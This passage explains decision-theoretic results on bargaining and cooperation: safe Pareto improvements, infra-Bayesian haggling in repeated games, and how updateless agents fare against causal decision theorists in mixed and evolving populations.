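| Prisoner's dilemma | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In Chicken, the guarantee saves each driver 8 units. It doesn't help when players divide $10, because giving one player the whole $10 is Pareto optimal, and the other player then gets nothing, the same as if they had failed to agree. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guaranteed payoff is lower than the payoff from mutual defection, because the outcomes in which one player exploits the other are Pareto optimal.

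The theorem therefore protects players from outcomes that are worse for them than giving in completely. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a forum post that explains the result, gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the theorem rules out annihilation, but they could still fail to agree on how to divide something and end up worse off than if they had shared it.

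The guarantee can also encourage aggression, for the same reason as the coin toss. If two drivers are certain that any crash will become an outcome worth 1 to each, neither has anything to lose by daring. Both may dare and get 1 each, whereas fear of a crash might have led both to swerve and get 2 each. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3, which compares a player's possible programs while holding its beliefs about the other player fixed, not a world where such programs are available with one where they aren't.

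Proposition 5 in the paper shows that, in bargaining problems, players who keep renegotiating need not reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. For any number of rounds and any margin above the Pareto meet minimum, however small, some beliefs satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 3 but leave the players within that margin. This is true even if every round makes both players strictly better off.

Suppose each assistant in the scheduling game thinks the other will concede almost everything in the last round. Each then concedes as little as it can in every round. If both do this, they might end up with 1.01 each, even though tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each on average. More rounds don't help, because each assistant can make its concessions smaller. So these assumptions alone don't guarantee the players more than the Pareto meet minimum.

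The economist Matthew Rabin had already proved that players get at least these payoffs if they negotiate beforehand and know one another's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues reach the same minimum when players may be wrong about what the others will do. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements*, Yudkowsky's method for agents with different ideas of fairness also secures this minimum if everyone uses it, but he didn't prove that each agent would choose to.

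### Do the players have to be updateless?

These results don't require UDT. The players maximise expected utility given their current beliefs, and a CDT agent could do that when it chooses a program for others to read. The forum post notes that a program can also represent an AI system's choice of successor. Like UDT agents, the players settle on a complete plan before play begins and then follow it. But their ability to commit makes this possible, whatever theory they used to choose the plan.

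UDT agents may fall outside these results. According to the post, the results require each player to think that its choice of program gives negligible evidence about the other player's choice, or else to ignore such evidence, as a CDT agent would. A UDT agent that thinks its choice is logically correlated with its opponent's meets neither condition. The correlation might help it. For example, if it knew its opponent was an exact copy, it could choose a program that tosses a shared coin in Chicken and expect a payoff of 2.5. But the proof doesn't cover partial correlation, which the post lists as an open question.

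### Agents that learn to lower their demands

Safe Pareto improvements rely on agents being able to read and trust one another's programs. Kosoy has suggested a way for agents without this ability to reach efficient outcomes by learning from repeated play. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a forum post written under her guidance, describes the idea.

A Bayesian agent can learn to predict its surroundings only if its prior gives some probability to a correct description of them. This is hard when the surroundings include an equally complex agent, because neither agent can fully model what the other might do. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might be that the other player will cooperate in every even-numbered round, with no claim about the odd-numbered ones. The agent values a hypothesis by the payoff it could be sure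 of if the hypothesis were true, assuming the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

In the post's model, the agents play the same game forever and care about the distant future nearly as much as the present. Each starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a prior over them, and repeats the following steps:

1. It discards every hypothesis that its experience has contradicted.
2. Among those that remain, it finds the ones that promise the highest payoff.
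3. It picks one of these at random, weighted by its prior.
4. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, and then returns to the first step.

The list always includes the hypothesis that anything can happen, which no observation can contradict, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses. The agent's "demand" is the payoff it can count on if its current hypothesis is true. Since it tries the most optimistic hypotheses first, its demand starts high and falls as the other player's behavior rules them out.

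### Haggling in a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Alice and Bob both use this procedure in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each begins with the hypothesis that the other will always cooperate, in which case defecting would earn 3 per round. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail in the first round.

They then try slightly less ambitious hypotheses. Alice might suppose that Bob will repeatedly cooperate nine times and then defect once, whatever she does. She would then average 2.8 per round by always defecting. If Bob is trying something similar, he defects too, and both hypotheses fail again. The two players' combined payoff is never more than 4 per round, so as long as both demand more than 2, at least one will be disappointed.

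Once Alice's and Bob's demands have both fallen to 2, mutual cooperation would satisfy them, but they still have to start cooperating in the same round. The post solves this with "password" hypotheses. Alice might suppose that if she plays a particular sequence, such as cooperate, defect, defect, cooperate, Bob will cooperate from then on for as long as she does. If she finishes her password while Bob is still in the middle of his, he may defect, in which case she tries another. If they finish in the same round, both start cooperating. Nothing then contradicts either hypothesis, so they cooperate forever.

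Their passwords have different lengths, so the times at which each player finishes one resemble the steps of a random walk. With enough passwords, the two walks should reach the same round before either player runs out. This is a plausible account of what usually happens, but the post doesn't prove it. The players may also accidentally use up some of the passwords they need while their demands are still too high.

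The result also depends on how fast each player's demand falls. If Bob has fewer ambitious hypotheses than Alice, he might lower his demand to 1.5 while she still demands 2.25. They can meet both demands if they both cooperate in three rounds out of four and Alice exploits Bob in the fourth. This outcome is Pareto optimal, but it favours Alice.

If Bob comes down much faster still, he may settle on the hypothesis that anything can happen. His best policy is then to defect forever, which guarantees him 1. Alice's best reply is to defect too, so they get 1 each. The post conjectures that two players always end up either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or in a case like this one, where one player gets only what it can guarantee itself and the other plays its best reply. The second kind of ending can still be Pareto optimal. For example, two friends may prefer different pubs but would rather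 drink together than alone. If one insists on his favourite, the other's best reply is to join him, which is Pareto optimal.

### Three players

With three or more players, some can form a coalition. In the post's model, a coalition locks in as soon as its members can guarantee their current demands whatever the others do. The players left out then have to adapt to what the coalition is doing.

In one of the post's examples, each of three players names another. If two name each other, they share a prize, say 5 each, and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets a smaller amount, say 4. Suppose all three start by demanding 5 and keep trying until two of them happen to match. The result, (5, 5, 0), is Pareto optimal. But before they start, each player has a one in three chance of being left out, so each expects only about 3.3, less than the 4 they would each get by agreeing never to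 pair up.

The outcome itself can also be inefficient. In another example, Alice, Bob and Charlie lower their demands at similar rates until Alice and Bob reach a demand they can satisfy. The haggling stops there, although a Pareto improvement is available. With different priors, their demands would fall at different rates, and they might reach a different outcome.

The post leaves some rules for coalitions unsettled. A group might be able to guarantee its members more by acting at random, as long as outsiders couldn't predict its moves. But the agents in this model follow fixed patterns that outsiders may learn to match, so the group may be able to guarantee less.

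### What has been proved about haggling

The post does prove a lower bound on each agent's payoff. If the other players' behaviour fits one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent's average payoff approaches at least the amount guaranteed under that hypothesis as the agent becomes more patient. In the prisoner's dilemma, the hypothesis that anything can happen always fits, so the theorem guarantees each player a payoff of 1, the same as from mutual defection. The only support for expecting more is the informal argument about passwords.

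Even that argument covers only a toy model. The hypotheses can specify which moves are possible but not their probabilities, so an agent can't suppose that its opponent defects at random 10% of the time. The agents must also be able to recover from any mistake. This rules out an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, because the agent's first optimistic experiment would permanently end that cooperation. All the players must use the same general kind of learning procedure, though their priors and hypotheses may differ.

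Kosoy later reviewed the post and acknowledged that she was hardly impartial, since it was based on her own work. She thought it could be an important step towards understanding how agents interact, but wrote that there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". She knew that every two-player game has at least one efficient outcome of the kind haggling could settle on, but not whether this was true for games with more players.

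### Floors and frontiers

If the conjecture held, haggling would achieve more than renegotiation. Two haggling agents typically reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, while renegotiating players might each get only slightly more than they would in their worst Pareto-optimal outcome. But DiGiovanni and colleagues have proved their result, and it applies to a game played only once, where a driver who has just crashed can't lower her demand and try again. The post's author notes that haggling would need a new idea even if agents played many games but met a new opponent each time, since no pair could then lock in a good outcome.

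According to the post, infra-Bayesian agents also learn to act as FDT recommends in most problems like Newcomb's. But Alice and Bob cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma for other reasons. They start out optimistic, give up hypotheses that fail, and have enough passwords left when their demands become compatible. They rely on what they observe at every stage.

A renegotiation program and a haggling procedure are both policies, so a UDT agent could adopt either, but only if that policy looked best under its prior. In the earlier example, a UDT driver who expects more than about 7% of the others to punish renegotiation will submit a program that simply dares, and she will crash if she meets another driver with the same prior.

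## How do updateless agents fare among agents of other kinds?

A UDT agent defects against a known CDT agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each gets a payoff of 1. Defenders of UDT therefore limit the claim about Pareto optimality to pairs of UDT agents. The narrower claim is a weaker reason to converge on UDT, because an agent benefits only if the agents it meets have already converged.

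The result changes if the CDT agent moves first and the UDT agent sees its move. The UDT agent can then adopt a policy of matching that move, like the fast agent in the earlier example. If the CDT agent knows this, it cooperates because doing so causes the UDT agent to cooperate, and each gets 2. If the UDT agent moves first, the CDT agent defects whatever the UDT agent does, so both defect and each gets 1.

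### A population of strangers

Now suppose a fraction q of a large population follows UDT and the rest follow CDT. The agents play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in random pairs. Everyone knows q, but nobody can tell which kind of opponent they are facing.

The CDT agents defect. The UDT agents all reason in the same way, so they all make the same move. If they cooperate, each gets 2 from a UDT opponent and 0 from a CDT opponent, or 2q on average. If they defect, everybody defects and gets 1. They therefore cooperate only if q is above one half. While they do, a CDT agent gets 3 from each UDT opponent and 1 from each CDT opponent, which averages 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. That is always exactly 1 more than a UDT agent gets:

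| Share of UDT agents | UDT agent's average | CDT agent's average | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.98 | 2.98 | 1.99 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 55% | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.55 |
| 45% (UDT agents defect) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

UDT agents do worse than CDT agents in this game, even though they choose the best policy and the game has no predictors. A UDT agent considers what would happen if its algorithm returned "defect". Every other UDT agent would then defect too, leaving it with 1, so it cannot get the CDT agent's 2.98 by choosing to defect. A UDT agent that defected because of a hardware fault would get 2.98, since the fault would not affect the others. A UDT agent also cannot join the minority by deciding at random, because the rest would do the same. If they all cooperate with probability c, each averages 1 + c(2q − 1), which is highest at c = 1 whenever q is above one half.

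Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, makes FDT compete directly with other theories and proposes a pragmatic standard for choosing between them. All of them are meant to maximise expected utility, so we should use whichever does so most effectively. By this standard, the better theory here depends on whether we compare agents within this population or compare uniform populations. CDT agents do better than the UDT agents around them, but a population of only UDT agents averages 2, while one of only CDT agents averages 1.

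### If the winners multiply

Suppose each agent leaves as many offspring as its payoff, and the offspring use their parent's theory. While the UDT agents cooperate, their share in the next generation is 2q²/(1 + q), where q is their current share. A starting share of 99% falls to about 93% after five generations, 53% after ten and 36% after eleven.

At that point the UDT agents start defecting, everyone gets 1, and the shares stop changing. The CDT agents' share grows only until there are too few cooperators to make cooperation worthwhile. Then they lose their advantage, so they don't drive UDT out. By then the population's average payoff has fallen from 1.99 to 1, and the CDT agents get about a third of what they got at the start.

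### Dai's three-agent game

Dai described a small version of this problem in 2009, using timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Omega has built two TDT agents that can't modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Someone else designs a third agent, and Omega's two agents get to read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, without telling either which opponent it has. With the payoffs used so far, the TDT agents would be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so Dai made cooperation more valuable:

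| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the third agent follows CDT, each TDT agent is equally likely to face it or the other TDT agent. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5, and defecting has a payoff of 1 because the other TDT agent would defect too. So the TDT agents cooperate and the CDT agent gets 6. If the third agent follows TDT, all three cooperate and the third agent gets 5. The designer should therefore submit a CDT agent, whichever theory the designer follows.

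Dai thinks this undermines a major argument for UDT. The case for convergence was that CDT agents would rewrite themselves once they saw that their theory made them do worse, but here a CDT agent gets an extra unit, even though the other players read its code. He distinguishes the game from one in which Omega fines agents for using UDT. In this game no one penalises agents for their theory, and any program that defected in the same way would get the 6.

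In the large population, the UDT agents have no reason to convert either. Dai notes that a UDT agent considering a switch to CDT would infer that the other UDT agents were switching too, and would expect to get 1. So the two kinds of agent don't converge on one decision theory, even though they are free to rewrite themselves.

Yudkowsky replied that the TDT agents might defect whenever they saw that the designer had submitted a CDT agent. A designer who foresaw this would submit a TDT agent, because submitting a CDT agent would bring 1 unit instead of 5. But each TDT agent would lose 1.5 units by carrying out the threat, so a designer who was certain to submit a CDT agent anyway could expect them to give in. Each side wants the other to treat its policy as settled, which is the problem that drives commitment races. Yudkowsky listed the question of who goes first as unsolved.

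The threat also can't prevent CDT agents from arising by random mutation, because mutations don't respond to incentives. Another commenter imagined Bob, a child born into a population of TDT agents with a mutation that makes him use CDT. Bob looks like everyone else and does better than his neighbours all his life. If the UDT agents in the large population all defected as soon as CDT agents reached some small share, they would stop the CDT agents from spreading, but they would also give up the cooperation they wanted to protect.

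### Is it only an advantage of being rare?

Others have replied that the CDT agents benefit from being rare and unrecognised. One compared them to people who know they can get away with cheating while everyone else thinks cheating is impossible. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because everyone in Dai's game knows how many CDT agents there are and assigns the right probability to meeting one.

A better argument uses a population of only UDT agents, 99% of them in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms. They don't know the colour of their opponent's room. The agents in red rooms might reason that their position differs from the majority's, and that the agents in blue rooms will cooperate anyway because they mostly meet one another. If so, the red agents defect and get 2.98 while the blue agents get 1.98, the same figures as before, even though everyone follows UDT.

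The commenter who proposed this saw that it works only if the agents' priors already include the colour of their rooms. If they learn the colour later, they choose a policy for both colours beforehand. Cooperating in both rooms is worth 2, while cooperating only in blue ones is worth 0.99 × 1.98 + 0.01 × 2.98 = 1.99, so the red agents cooperate too. The problem is harder if every agent has its own serial number and knows it from the start. Each might then regard itself as a minority of one and defect, leaving everyone with 1. Yudkowsky had pointed out that small groups that all reason this way form one large group. Whether the agents would notice this depends on how they judge logical correlation, which UDT does not specify.

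A related reply is that the larger group is at a disadvantage because it has more members to look after. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2, whatever the opponent does. Suppose two groups each choose a strategy to maximise their own members' average payoff. A group that makes up a share g of the population gains 2g per member from its own cooperation and loses 1, so it cooperates only if it is the majority. If the groups make up 60% and 40% of the population, the majority cooperates and gets 1.2 per member, while the minority defects and gets 2.2.

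Dai objected that TDT agents don't care about one another, so one would attack another and take its resources if it could do so without consequences for itself. He also objected that the situation isn't symmetrical. If two CDT agents and one TDT agent play his game, the CDT agents defect and the TDT agent gets no advantage from being the only one of its kind.

The same is true of the large population. When UDT agents are in the minority, the CDT agents around them defect, so the UDT agents' best option is to defect too, which gets them 1. They do worse if they overestimate their numbers. For example, UDT agents who make up 30% of the population but think they make up 60% will cooperate and average 0.6, while the CDT agents average 1.6. A minority can benefit only from a majority that cooperates, and a CDT majority never does. So rarity explains why CDT agents get more when they are few, but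 it doesn't explain why UDT agents fail to get more when they are few.

### If agents can recognise one another

These cases all assume that the players can't tell whom they are facing. If UDT agents can tell, they cooperate with one another and defect against CDT agents. They then average 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, while CDT agents get 1, so UDT agents do better however few they are.

UDT agents can do better than CDT agents even with imperfect recognition. Suppose UDT agents detect a CDT opponent with probability d, never mistake one another for CDT agents, and cooperate with everyone they don't detect. They then do better than the CDT agents if d is above 1/(1 + q), where q is the fraction of the population that follows UDT. They must detect slightly more than half of their CDT opponents when 99% of the population follows UDT, and about two thirds when UDT agents are barely a majority. CDT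 agents therefore have a reason to disguise themselves, and the outcome may depend on whether disguise or detection is easier.

UDT agents can also benefit from meeting their own kind more often than they would by chance, for example because agents that share a theory live near one another. Suppose each agent meets its own kind with probability r and otherwise draws an opponent at random. UDT agents who cooperate then score 2r − 1 more on average than CDT agents, whatever their share of the population, so they do better if r is above one half.

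With more than two players, even perfect recognition may not be enough. In the 2011 forum post *Decision Theory Paradox*, Omega repeatedly picks three agents, shows them each other's source code and asks each one privately to cooperate or defect. An agent that cooperates gives each of the other two agents three children, while one that defects gets two children itself. Each agent wants as many children of its own as possible.

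Suppose agents meet in random groups of three, where defecting brings an agent two children and cooperating gives each of the others three. Two TDT agents grouped with a program that always defects will cooperate, since this gets them three children each instead of two, but they can't exclude the defector from the benefit, so it gets eight. Three TDT agents get six each. In any other group, everybody defects and gets two. If a share x of the population follows TDT and the rest always defect, a TDT agent averages 2 + 2x + 2x² children and a defector averages 2 + 6x². These are equal when x is one half, and the population settles there, with 3.5 children per agent instead of the six that TDT agents would have without defectors. If defecting instead brings 200 children and cooperating gives the others 201 each, the defectors end up outnumbering the TDT agents by 100 to 1.

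"CliqueBots", which cooperate only if both other players are CliqueBots, do better than either of the other two types. They don't support free riders, and they eventually reduce both other types to a negligible share of the population.

### Winning a game and spreading

In the author's intended solution, the TDT agents got what they wanted, because they wanted children and didn't care about later generations. If they had cared about all their descendants, they would have refused to cooperate whenever one of the three players was a free rider, because the free rider's offspring would exploit their own. A sequel, *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, argues more generally that when consequentialism seems to give terrible advice, the cause may be a short-sighted utility function or a poor decision theory.

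Some people have similarly answered Dai that a UDT agent that wanted its kind to spread could behave like a CDT agent and do just as well, so if it falls behind, it does so because it prefers a higher payoff now. This is true if the agent cares about its share of the population, but it doesn't follow if the agent cares about how many descendants it has. In the earlier example, where UDT agents fall from 99% of the population to 36%, each of the original UDT agents has about 330 descendants by the eleventh generation. If they had defected from the start, each would have had one. Since they can't single out CDT opponents, cooperating gives them more descendants as long as they are in the majority, even though it gives the CDT agents still more.

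An agent that cares about relative numbers is playing a different, zero-sum game, in which mutual cooperation has no special appeal. It might have good reason to care, for instance if the more numerous kind would later use its numbers to take everything. But in that case, the problem's original payoff table left out something the agents wanted.

### What selection favours

Economists have studied a similar question about preferences using the "indirect evolutionary approach", in which people act on their own preferences, which may differ from the payoffs that determine how many offspring they leave. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies such people when they are paired at random to play a game. If players can observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If they can't, only Nash equilibria can be stable, and every strict equilibrium,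 in which a player who deviates alone does worse, is stable. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so it is stable when preferences are hidden. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) reaches the same conclusion for games whose players come from separate populations.

These results are about preferences, so they apply to decision theories only by analogy. Still, selection acts on what agents do, and a selfish UDT agent that recognises other UDT agents behaves much like an agent that enjoys cooperating with its own kind. Such agents can invade a population of defectors by what biologists and economists call a secret handshake. If a small share m of the population can recognise one another in a fraction p of their meetings, and they cooperate when they recognise each other and defect otherwise, they average 1 + mp while the ordinary defectors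 get 1. The newcomers do better however small p is, because they cooperate only with each other.

Dekel and colleagues found that even a rare signal can make a strict equilibrium unstable if it fully reveals the opponent's preferences. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium remains stable, however often players receive it. Errors matter because they expose cooperators to defectors. Suppose newcomers who cooperate with those they take for their own kind make up 1% of a population of defectors. They recognise one another 60% of the time but also mistake half of all defectors for newcomers. They lose half a unit on average in each meeting with a defector, and they have 99 such meetings for every one with another newcomer, so they die out long before they are common enough to benefit from cooperating.

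Selection for efficiency does not favour only UDT either, since programs as simple as Howard's MIRROR can also spread among defectors. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* points out that if agents can commit to an action regardless of what they believe about the other player, those that maximise a utility function that includes concern for others are no longer the only stable kind.

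A commenter on *Decision Theory Paradox* argued that no strategy can win everywhere, using the example of two kinds of CliqueBot, A and B, that each cooperate only with their own kind. An all-A population is stable, and so is an all-B population. A small group of UDT agents couldn't take over both, since they can't pass for both A and B. Each population would be perfectly efficient among its own members, but an A would defect against a B.
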